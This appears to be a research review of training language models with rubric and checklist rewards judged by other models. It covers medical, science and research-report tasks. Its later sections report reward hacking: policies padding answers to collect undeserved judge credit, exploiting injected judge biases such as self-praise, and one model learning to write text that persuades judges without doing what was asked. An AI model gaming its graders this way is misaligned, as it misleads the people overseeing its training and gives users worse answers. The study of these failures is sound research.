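| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0 |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubrics a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics written from the question alone led to a score 8 points higher than using a judge without a rubric, so writing down the criteria helps even when it adds no outside knowledge. Writing the rubrics with a reference answer added about 4 more points. A model that writes better rubrics can make up part of that gain without the reference answer. GPT-4o's rubrics, written without reference answers, led to a score of 34.2, compared with 31.9 for those of a seven-billion-parameter model and 32.4 for o3-mini's in a separate set of runs.

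The content of the criteria mattered more than their number. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 35.6, and dropping the pitfall criteria did not lower it. Replacing the rubrics with general criteria such as "contains correct information" lowered it to 29.0. With general criteria, the judge has to work out what a correct answer to each question would say, and a weak judge lacks the knowledge to do that.

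### Help for small judges

That suggests rubrics should help small judges most. To test this, the team had o3 make subtly worse versions of 3,027 good medical answers, for instance by removing a safety warning. Judges scored both versions, and the team counted how often the good one scored higher. Rubrics made judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters more accurate, and the smallest judges improved most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less. If the good answers also served as the references, the test partly checked which answer the rubric was written from.

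The team then trained policies with different judges:

| Judge during training | With rubrics (implicit) | Without rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7 | 22.0 |

The smallest judge gained 4.7 points from the rubrics and the next two gained less than a point each. Gunjal and colleagues say that rubrics also made the results more consistent across judges, but the range of scores only narrowed from 3.4 points to 2.9. The smallest judge with rubrics also trained a better policy than judges two and four times its size, which is odd and suggests that differences of a point or two here are noise.

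### Checklist scores as preference pairs

Another way to train on rubric scores is to use them only to choose between two answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) calls its version Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback and applies it to 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. It works in four steps:

1. Models of four sizes answer the instruction, and a larger model (Qwen2.5-72B) reads the answers and lists the ways an answer could fail. This list becomes a checklist of yes-or-no questions with weights.
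2. The policy writes two answers.
3. The 72-billion-parameter model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every question, 25 times over, and the method averages these scores. If a program can check the requirement, such as a minimum number of commas, its result counts for half.
4. The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one.

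The policy then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO does not use the size of the difference in their scores. Unlike GRPO, this procedure grades all the answers before training, so the judge never grades answers the policy writes during training.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved on all five benchmarks. Four of them appear here, along with two rival ways of choosing the preferred answer:

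| How the preferred answer was chosen | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Comparison with the second row isolates the checklist's effect unusually well, because both runs used the same judge, sampled 25 times with nearly the same prompt. Training on the judge's scores made the policy slightly worse without a checklist and better with one. An example from the data suggests why. Asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the policy produced one good answer and one string of fragments from several languages. The judge gave both 100 without a checklist, but with one it gave the good answer 95 and the fragments 0.

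The trained reward model still did better on general conversation, especially on AlpacaEval. It also picked people's preferred answer more often on RewardBench, a test for reward models, scoring 89.9% on the hard chat questions compared with 80.7% for the checklist. So a judge's accuracy at picking the preferred answer doesn't reliably predict how well a policy trained on its scores will perform.

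As with the medical rubrics, the checklists worked better when their writer had answers to read. Checklists written from the instruction alone led to a FollowBench score of 72.8 instead of 75.3, though they did as well on InFoBench. In early trials, the policy began to describe the requested answer in outline instead of writing it, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

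### When the test is another rubric

Many of the largest gains above come from tests in which a model checks answers against written criteria, which is also how the policies were trained. Rubrics as Rewards used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for both training and testing, so a policy could score well by learning what that judge accepts.

An experiment with a different final judge makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a weighted rubric score from GPT-4o-mini as the reward, and graded the final answers with GPT-5.4. The score on 300 HealthBench questions rose from 23.5 to 32.9. But the answers also grew much longer, and a long answer can meet more criteria whichever model grades it.

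Tests with fixed answers avoid the problem. On GPQA-Diamond, the best policy of Gunjal and colleagues scored 4.5 points, or nine questions, above the baseline policy, which was trained with a judge that had no rubric. The best policy's score had a standard deviation of 4 points over four repeats of the test, and the policies trained with explicit aggregation scored below the baseline. These results are weak evidence that the best policy got better at science.

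In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer more directly. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they used a model to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions with rubrics. The judge sees the passage behind each question and can give partial credit on a criterion, while the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers without seeing the passage. The judge also writes a brief reason, which isn't used in training.

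On new questions of the same kind, the policy's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary training on example answers. The same judge graded answers in both training and testing, and the team had not yet checked its grades against those of people or other judges.

The table compares these results with those of other experiments that used both kinds of test. The middle four rows come from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used a different judge for the final grading and averaged results over three training runs. It trained its science policies on the questions and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. The last row is a result that the *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites for another model, ConRub-Med.

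| Policy and subject | Score on a rubric-graded test | Score on a test with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, technical documents | New rubrics: 26.1 → 71.7 | GPQA Main: 25.2 → 33.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, science | ResearchQA: 51.8 → 62.9 | GPQA-Diamond: 41.1 → 44.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, science | ResearchQA: 55.9 → 65.8 | GPQA-Diamond: 42.9 → 49.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, medicine | HealthBench: 26.1 → 31.9 | MedQA: 65.2 → 62.6 |
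| Qwen3, 8 billion, medicine | HealthBench: 31.4 → 36.4 | MedQA: 69.0 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, medicine | HealthBench Hard: 9.5 → 33.2 | MedXpertQA: 22.4 → 17.6 |

The rubric-graded scores rise in every row, so these policies learned to meet criteria on questions they had not seen. Scores on questions with fixed answers rise in science but fall or stay level in medicine. The science rubrics mostly give points for particular facts and reasoning steps, which multiple-choice questions also test. The medical rubrics give many points for advice that any careful answer could include, which a policy can learn to add without knowing more medicine.

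The gain in the first row is hard to interpret. The untrained Llama scored about 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing among four options. It may have failed to give its answers in the expected form, and training could have fixed that rather than its reasoning. Bhattarai and colleagues report a single training run. They also did not run GPQA on the model trained on example answers, so any extra practice with scientific questions might have produced the gain. The improvements were smaller on mathematics, where the untrained model was well above chance. Scores rose from 50.1 to 52.9 on MATH and from 84.5 to 85.4 on the easier GSM8K.

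Checklist feedback shows a similar contrast. It raised the score by 6 points on InFoBench, which, like a checklist, splits each instruction into yes-or-no requirements. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, it raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, but the researchers warn that small differences on that benchmark are probably noise.

### Models trained with rubric rewards

Several developers have described models they trained this way. One of the earliest was Rubicon-preview, from Inclusion AI, Ant Group and Zhejiang University. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to extend reinforcement learning to creative and open-ended writing. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, the team fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model using more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training examples. The model gained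 5.2 points on humanities-focused benchmarks and sounded less like an AI.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that writes long research reports. Its developers found that a large model would need dozens of calls to check one report against a full rubric, so they trained a smaller judge. A strong model graded sample reports and explained its scores, and the small judge learned to imitate both the scores and the explanations before further training with reinforcement learning. The policy learned only from the weighted verdicts, not from the explanations.

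The developers also dropped partial credit. At first, their judge chose between "fully", "partially" and "not satisfied", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. They later converted these to yes or no so that the rewards for good and bad reports would differ more clearly. In their experience, matching human experts often depended more on the quality of the rubrics than on the strength of the judge.

NAVER built KMed-31B for hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company. NAVER started from Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT and trained a specialist model for each kind of task. The specialists for exam questions and diagnoses learned from answer keys. The specialist for conversations with patients and doctors first imitated 50,000 example answers, then trained on 10,000 simulated conversations with fixed rubrics. Another model, Kimi-K3, wrote these rubrics from the conversations alone, without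 reference answers. The last stage used 2,000 conversations and rubrics that changed during training, an approach that a later section covers.

NAVER then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Without a length adjustment, that model scores 51.5 on HealthBench Hard when it reasons before answering, up from 23.8 for Gemma. Its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed level or rose slightly. NAVER kept the exam training separate because training on one kind of task had tended to lower scores on the other. This may have protected the model from the losses on fixed-answer tests in the table above. The final scores combine all these stages, so they don't show how much the rubric reward contributed.

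## When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

A policy trained on rubric scores usually earns higher scores on new questions, but its answers may not be better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separately studies the two possible causes, a mistaken judge and an incomplete rubric. In its experiments, a stronger judge gave far less undeserved credit, but the trained model's answers still got worse overall.

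### One model, two judges and a panel

The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. For each subject, the team ran GRPO training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run.

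A panel of three frontier models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the resulting answers with the same rubrics. When grading the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in science were mostly lenient, with wrong passes making up 20% of its verdicts and wrong fails 4%.

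During training with the weak judge, that judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 25% to 38% by step 350, then fell to 36% by step 450. With the strong judge, the judge's and panel's scores stayed close together.

### Measuring undeserved credit

A rising score mixes real improvement with mistakes by the judge. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the model's answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had just started to pass, and checked which of them all three panel judges rejected:

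exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (weight of all newly passed criteria)

Suppose the model answers the parent of the feverish two-year-old at two successive checkpoints:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, earlier answer | Training judge, later answer | Panel, later answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs | 3 | Not met | Met | All three: met |
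| Gives a dose that fits the child's weight | 2 | Not met | Met | All three: not met |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Met | Met | All three: not met |

The training judge newly passes criteria worth 5 points, and the panel rejects one of them, the 2-point criterion on the dose, so the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. The verdict on plain language is also wrong, but it doesn't count because it isn't new. If at least one panel judge had accepted the dose, the rate would have been zero.

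With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the team trained larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions with the weak judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

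The rate can rise even if the judge isn't making more mistakes. If the model in the example gained another 2 undeserved points in the next 25 steps but only 1 deserved point, the rate would rise to 67%. So part of the increase may come from real improvements running out. The conclusion for a developer is similar, because most of what the judge newly rewards late in training isn't in the answers.

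Both models were also scored on HealthBench as an outside check, with different rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (19% based on the paper's table of scores, although its text gives the loss as a quarter). The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level.

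Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. The scores Claude gave peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's scores fell 22 points from their peak. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down and couldn't make one curve fall as the other rises. By the end of the science run, though, every answer was hitting the length limit, so some of the decline there may come from answers being cut off.

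### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. The judge and the panel had both written justifications, which training ignores. GPT-5.4 used these to write a one-sentence explanation of the judge's error in each case, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples below illustrate the groups using the parent's question.

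| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Names warning signs and says where to get urgent care | Names the signs only |
| Assuming something the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | Says that aspirin is unsafe for young children | Recommends paracetamol and never mentions aspirin |
| Accepting something similar | 29.4% | Gives a dose that fits the child's weight | Gives a dose for the child's age |

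The judges passed the incomplete answers even though the grading instructions required them to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from checking rubrics in general rather than from one model's weaknesses. But both training judges and the model that described the errors are OpenAI models, so judges from other companies might make a different mix of errors.

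### Which flaws a policy finds

In ordinary training, a judge has many flaws, so it is hard to tell which ones the policy learned to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known flaws by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. They tried four features on two datasets, and in six of the eight settings the policy learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

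On HealthBench questions, a policy given a bonus of 0.5 for praising itself fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. This is direct evidence that a flaw in the judge can make useful training harmful, although a bonus of 0.5 is a large flaw.

The policy took much longer to exploit some flaws than others. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. In the first 60 steps, good answers had contained those words slightly more often than bad answers, and self-praise less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that, early in training, rewarding quality also reinforces whatever tends to accompany it. A judge's bias towards bulleted summaries might therefore cause trouble sooner than a bias towards something good answers rarely contain.

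Reducing a judge's errors doesn't always produce a better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two small policies with rubric rewards and varied the judge's scoring format. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, it agreed with stronger models less often. Yet the policy trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties and GRPO learns only from differences between answers' scores.

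Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the judge should write its reason before or after the verdict. Policies did best in 12 of 16 comparisons when the reason came after the verdict, and in three when it came first. The advantage was clearest with a three-billion-parameter judge, possibly because mistaken reasoning led it to wrong verdicts when it wrote the reason first. Many of the differences were small, and the final scores also came from a model using rubrics.

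### A signal for when to stop

Asking three frontier models to grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs the rubrics but no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they calculate how probable the model makes those answers when the rubric is in the prompt and when it is not:

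gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. As the model learns during training to write without the rubric what it would write with it, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops closing, the model has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria.

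The comparison works because the model already does well when given the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 75% with the rubric in its prompt and 25% without it. During training with the weak judge, its score without the rubric never rose above 38%. Putting the rubric in the prompt can't replace training, because real users don't supply one, but the model evidently had much of the required knowledge before training.

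In each of the four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training score was highest at or near the end of the run, so it couldn't be used to tell when the panel's score had peaked. The gap and the panel's score also had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly.

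In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score for all three model sizes, while choosing it by the training judge's score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The benefit in quality is therefore modest. The saving in computation could be larger, since the checkpoint selected by the gap for the seven-billion-parameter model came about halfway through training.

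### A careful judge with an incomplete rubric

The panel agreed with most of the strong judge's verdicts, so the model trained with that judge did meet more criteria. To test whether its answers were also better, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare them with the original model's answers to 500 medical questions, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

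In the comparison without a rubric, the three judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The team repeated the test with HealthBench questions:

| Quality | Medical questions: original | Medical questions: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
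| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical questions, completeness improved and everything else got worse. The changes on HealthBench were mostly in the same direction but much smaller. Among the 718 HealthBench questions that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric, judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57%.

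Training with the strong judge still did less damage than training with the weak one. The overall rating fell by about 1 point with the strong judge and 2.3 with the weak one in medicine, and by 0.3 and 1.7 in science. The judges without a rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 37.6% of science questions, its best result.

Tracking the self-internalization gap would not have revealed this problem. The gap kept narrowing until the end of the strong judge's medical run, because it measures how closely the model follows the rubric, including the rubric's errors.

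The instructions for the comparison without a rubric were not neutral either. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that the training produced. With other instructions, the preference for the original model might have been weaker.

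### Rewarding what an answer includes

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the problem is what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical questions. Presence-based criteria, which ask for something to appear in the answer, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which check for mistakes or unwanted content, had 8.6%, and criteria that fitted neither group had the remaining 1.1%.

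Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong. The doctor who wrote the parent's rubric could ask for warning signs and a dose and subtract points for aspirin, but she could not anticipate every other unsuitable medicine, false reassurance or irrelevant paragraph. The policy can therefore keep adding material, gaining points when it matches a criterion and usually losing none when it doesn't.

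The changes in the strong judge's medical run fit this explanation:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact (presence) | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items (presence) | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication (presence) | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer (presence) | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
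| A topic (presence) | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Nothing forbidden (absence) | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements (absence) | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers improved most, and they are among the easiest things to add to any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The team compared the model's answers to the same question at different checkpoints to see whether these changes went together. Comparing answers across questions could mislead, because difficult questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to these criteria. The answers seem to have gained errors mainly by making more claims.

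Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by changing the reward. They trained two policies from the same model and collection of rubrics, one on the usual rubric score and the other on that score combined with the share of the answer's sentences that were both necessary and correct.

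Judging without a rubric, GPT-5.4 preferred the first policy to the original model on only 10.6% of medical test questions, but preferred the policy trained with the combined reward on 68.0%. Both policies met a similar share of the rubric, but the combined reward made the answers 2.6 times shorter. So training on a rubric doesn't have to make answers worse if the reward also penalizes padding and errors. The experiment doesn't show which of the two penalties mattered more. The final judge's instructions, which were the same as in the earlier study, also favour short and accurate answers.

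### The criteria or the way they add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the worse answers to the weighted sum, in which easy criteria can make up for missing the crucial advice. To test this before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the judge score them again. Mentioning a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing changed it.

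Training then produced the kind of answer this reward favours. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text. Over three training runs, the average score on physician criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's own rubrics rose. This reversal appeared in every run, which is useful evidence because Mahmoud and colleagues had run each of their configurations only once.

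Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the physician score, so length alone does not explain the fall. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. This shows that the way criteria are combined matters. But most of the loss remained, and incomplete rubrics may well be part of the cause, because no way of combining criteria can penalise a fault that none of them mentions.

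The damage also depends on the subject. The researchers asked two judges, without a rubric, to choose between the original model and the one trained on rubric sums. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge preferred the original:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

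On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. On science tasks they disagreed almost completely, so a study that used only one judge could have reported either a great success or a serious failure. Even without a rubric, a preference depends on which model is judging.

### How far to trust the reference judges

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, similar to the agreement between human experts on such tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

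GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so by this test it was as good as the panel checking it. When the whole panel rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had passed, the panel may sometimes have been wrong. The exploitation rates of 15% to 28% for the strong judge are therefore less certain than the much higher rates for the weak one. Also, the experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained to get high scores from a judge.

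Requiring all three judges to agree protects against one judge's mistake, but not against a mistake they share. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with LLM judges supplying the reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it could name them before training. Using a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges rejected the same answers.

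These judges were much smaller than the frontier models in the panel, and they erred by rejecting correct answers rather than accepting bad ones. But the experiments suggest why undeserved credit can affect a model's answers to new questions. When a judge rewarded a form of answer, such as a long one, the model used that form everywhere, whereas it mostly repeated a rewarded wrong fact only on the same question. A policy that earns undeserved credit on unfamiliar medical questions has probably learned general habits of this kind.

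*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Policies trained with the judges that didn't reason ended up with almost perfect scores from their own judge but poor scores from the reference. Using larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the reference made it slightly more accurate, but the policy still exploited it. A policy can also learn to mislead judges that had no part in its training.

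Policies trained with reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters earned high scores from the reference judge as well. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to write text that persuaded judges of its quality without doing what the user had asked. It scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The team rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn against the trick, but it still worked.

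The reasoning judges had learned from the reference's written reasoning as well as its scores. A four-billion-parameter judge trained without the written reasoning agreed with the reference almost as often (85.1 instead of 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policies it trained scored well only with that judge. The written reasoning thus made a large difference to the policy, even though the policy learned only from the judge's scores.

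High scores from several judges can't rule out such deception in other experiments. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained probably hadn't learned to deceive this way, since the panel rated the models' answers lower when it judged them without a rubric.

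## Rewriting the rubric while the model trains

A rubric written before training covers the answers its author expected, but training changes the answers. Suppose that after a few hundred steps, all the chatbot's answers to the parent name the warning signs and use plain language, which together earn 4 of the 6 available points. Under GRPO, points that every answer earns no longer affect training, so only the dose criterion still distinguishes the answers. The policy may also have started doing something that no criterion penalises, such as opening with an assurance that the advice is complete. Faults missing from the rubric may explain much of the decline in answer quality under fixed rubrics. One remedy is to change the rubric as training proceeds, which NAVER also did in the last stage of training KMed-31B.

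### How DR Tulu adds and drops criteria

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DR Tulu* to train a deep research model, which searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long answer with citations. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 16,000 worked examples, mostly from GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. A fixed rubric works poorly for this task because its author can't know what the model's searches will find.

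Before training, a model searches for each question and writes an initial list of criteria from the results. (For 4,000 of the questions, the team used the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues instead.) These criteria stay in force for the whole run. Each time a question comes up, the method goes through five steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers, searching as it goes.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the material they retrieved and the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones, or none if the existing list is good enough. Positive criteria reward a strength or a relevant fact that an answer found. Negative criteria penalise a fault, such as copying a source word for word.
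3. GPT-4.1-mini grades each answer on the old and new criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The weighted sum is the rubric reward, and the team adds separate rewards for citations, searching and format.
4. GRPO updates the policy.
5. The program discards any added criterion on which all eight answers got the same score. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top five.

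If a share *p* of the answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, then:

standard deviation = √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

This standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers meet the criterion, 0.33 when one in eight does, and zero when all or none do. A criterion against a bad habit therefore tends to drop out once the policy stops showing it, and GPT-4.1 has to identify the problem again if it returns. A wide spread also doesn't show that a criterion is sound, since a judge that guesses will produce one too.

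An experiment on a single question illustrates the benefit, although the starting rubric was easy to improve because it had only one criterion. The task was to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, and the criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained Python code that supposedly produced the survey. When GPT-4.1 updated the criteria during training, it added a penalty for irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer than under the fixed rubric.

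### How much the new criteria helped

Shao and colleagues tested the model on four benchmarks of long answers, all of which use LLM judges:

| Model | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning (DR Tulu) | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
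| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

DR Tulu matched OpenAI's system on average, at about $0.002 per question instead of $1.80. It beat Tongyi, the best earlier open model, by 15.6 points, largely because citations make up half the score on ScholarQA-CS2 and Tongyi provides none. On the other three benchmarks, its lead averages 6.8 points.

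Reinforcement learning added 11.7 points to the average, but only a small part of this seems to come from changing the rubrics. When the team trained with the initial search-based criteria alone, the average over three of the benchmarks was at most 2 points lower. The gap widened during training, which is consistent with fixed criteria becoming less useful over time.

The source of the initial criteria also mattered a little. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on search results and to 55.6 with criteria a model wrote from memory. It barely changed, to 54.8, with a single general rubric for every question. Even with the search-based criteria, almost all the improvement was on ScholarQA-CS2, and the training also rewarded good citations directly.

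The method doesn't need a stronger model to write the criteria or judge the answers. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy was trained from, did both, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did.

The training reward can still be a poor guide to benchmark performance. A policy that skipped the imitation stage earned a higher reward than one that didn't, but scored much lower on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4.1-mini scores highly, or that the benchmarks check for things the training criteria left out. Within a single run, the reward and the benchmark scores usually rose together.

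### Criteria from pairs of answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with rubrics written by people. At each step, the method pairs each of eight answers from the current policy with an answer from either the starting model or the previous step's policy. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to look for signs of reward hacking and to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers. Another call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. In the published algorithm, these apply only to the current step, whereas DR Tulu carries up to five criteria forward.

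The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The "win rate" column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also compare answers without a rubric.

| Criteria used in training | Score on human-written rubrics | Win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
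|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics, fixed | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus general criteria | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
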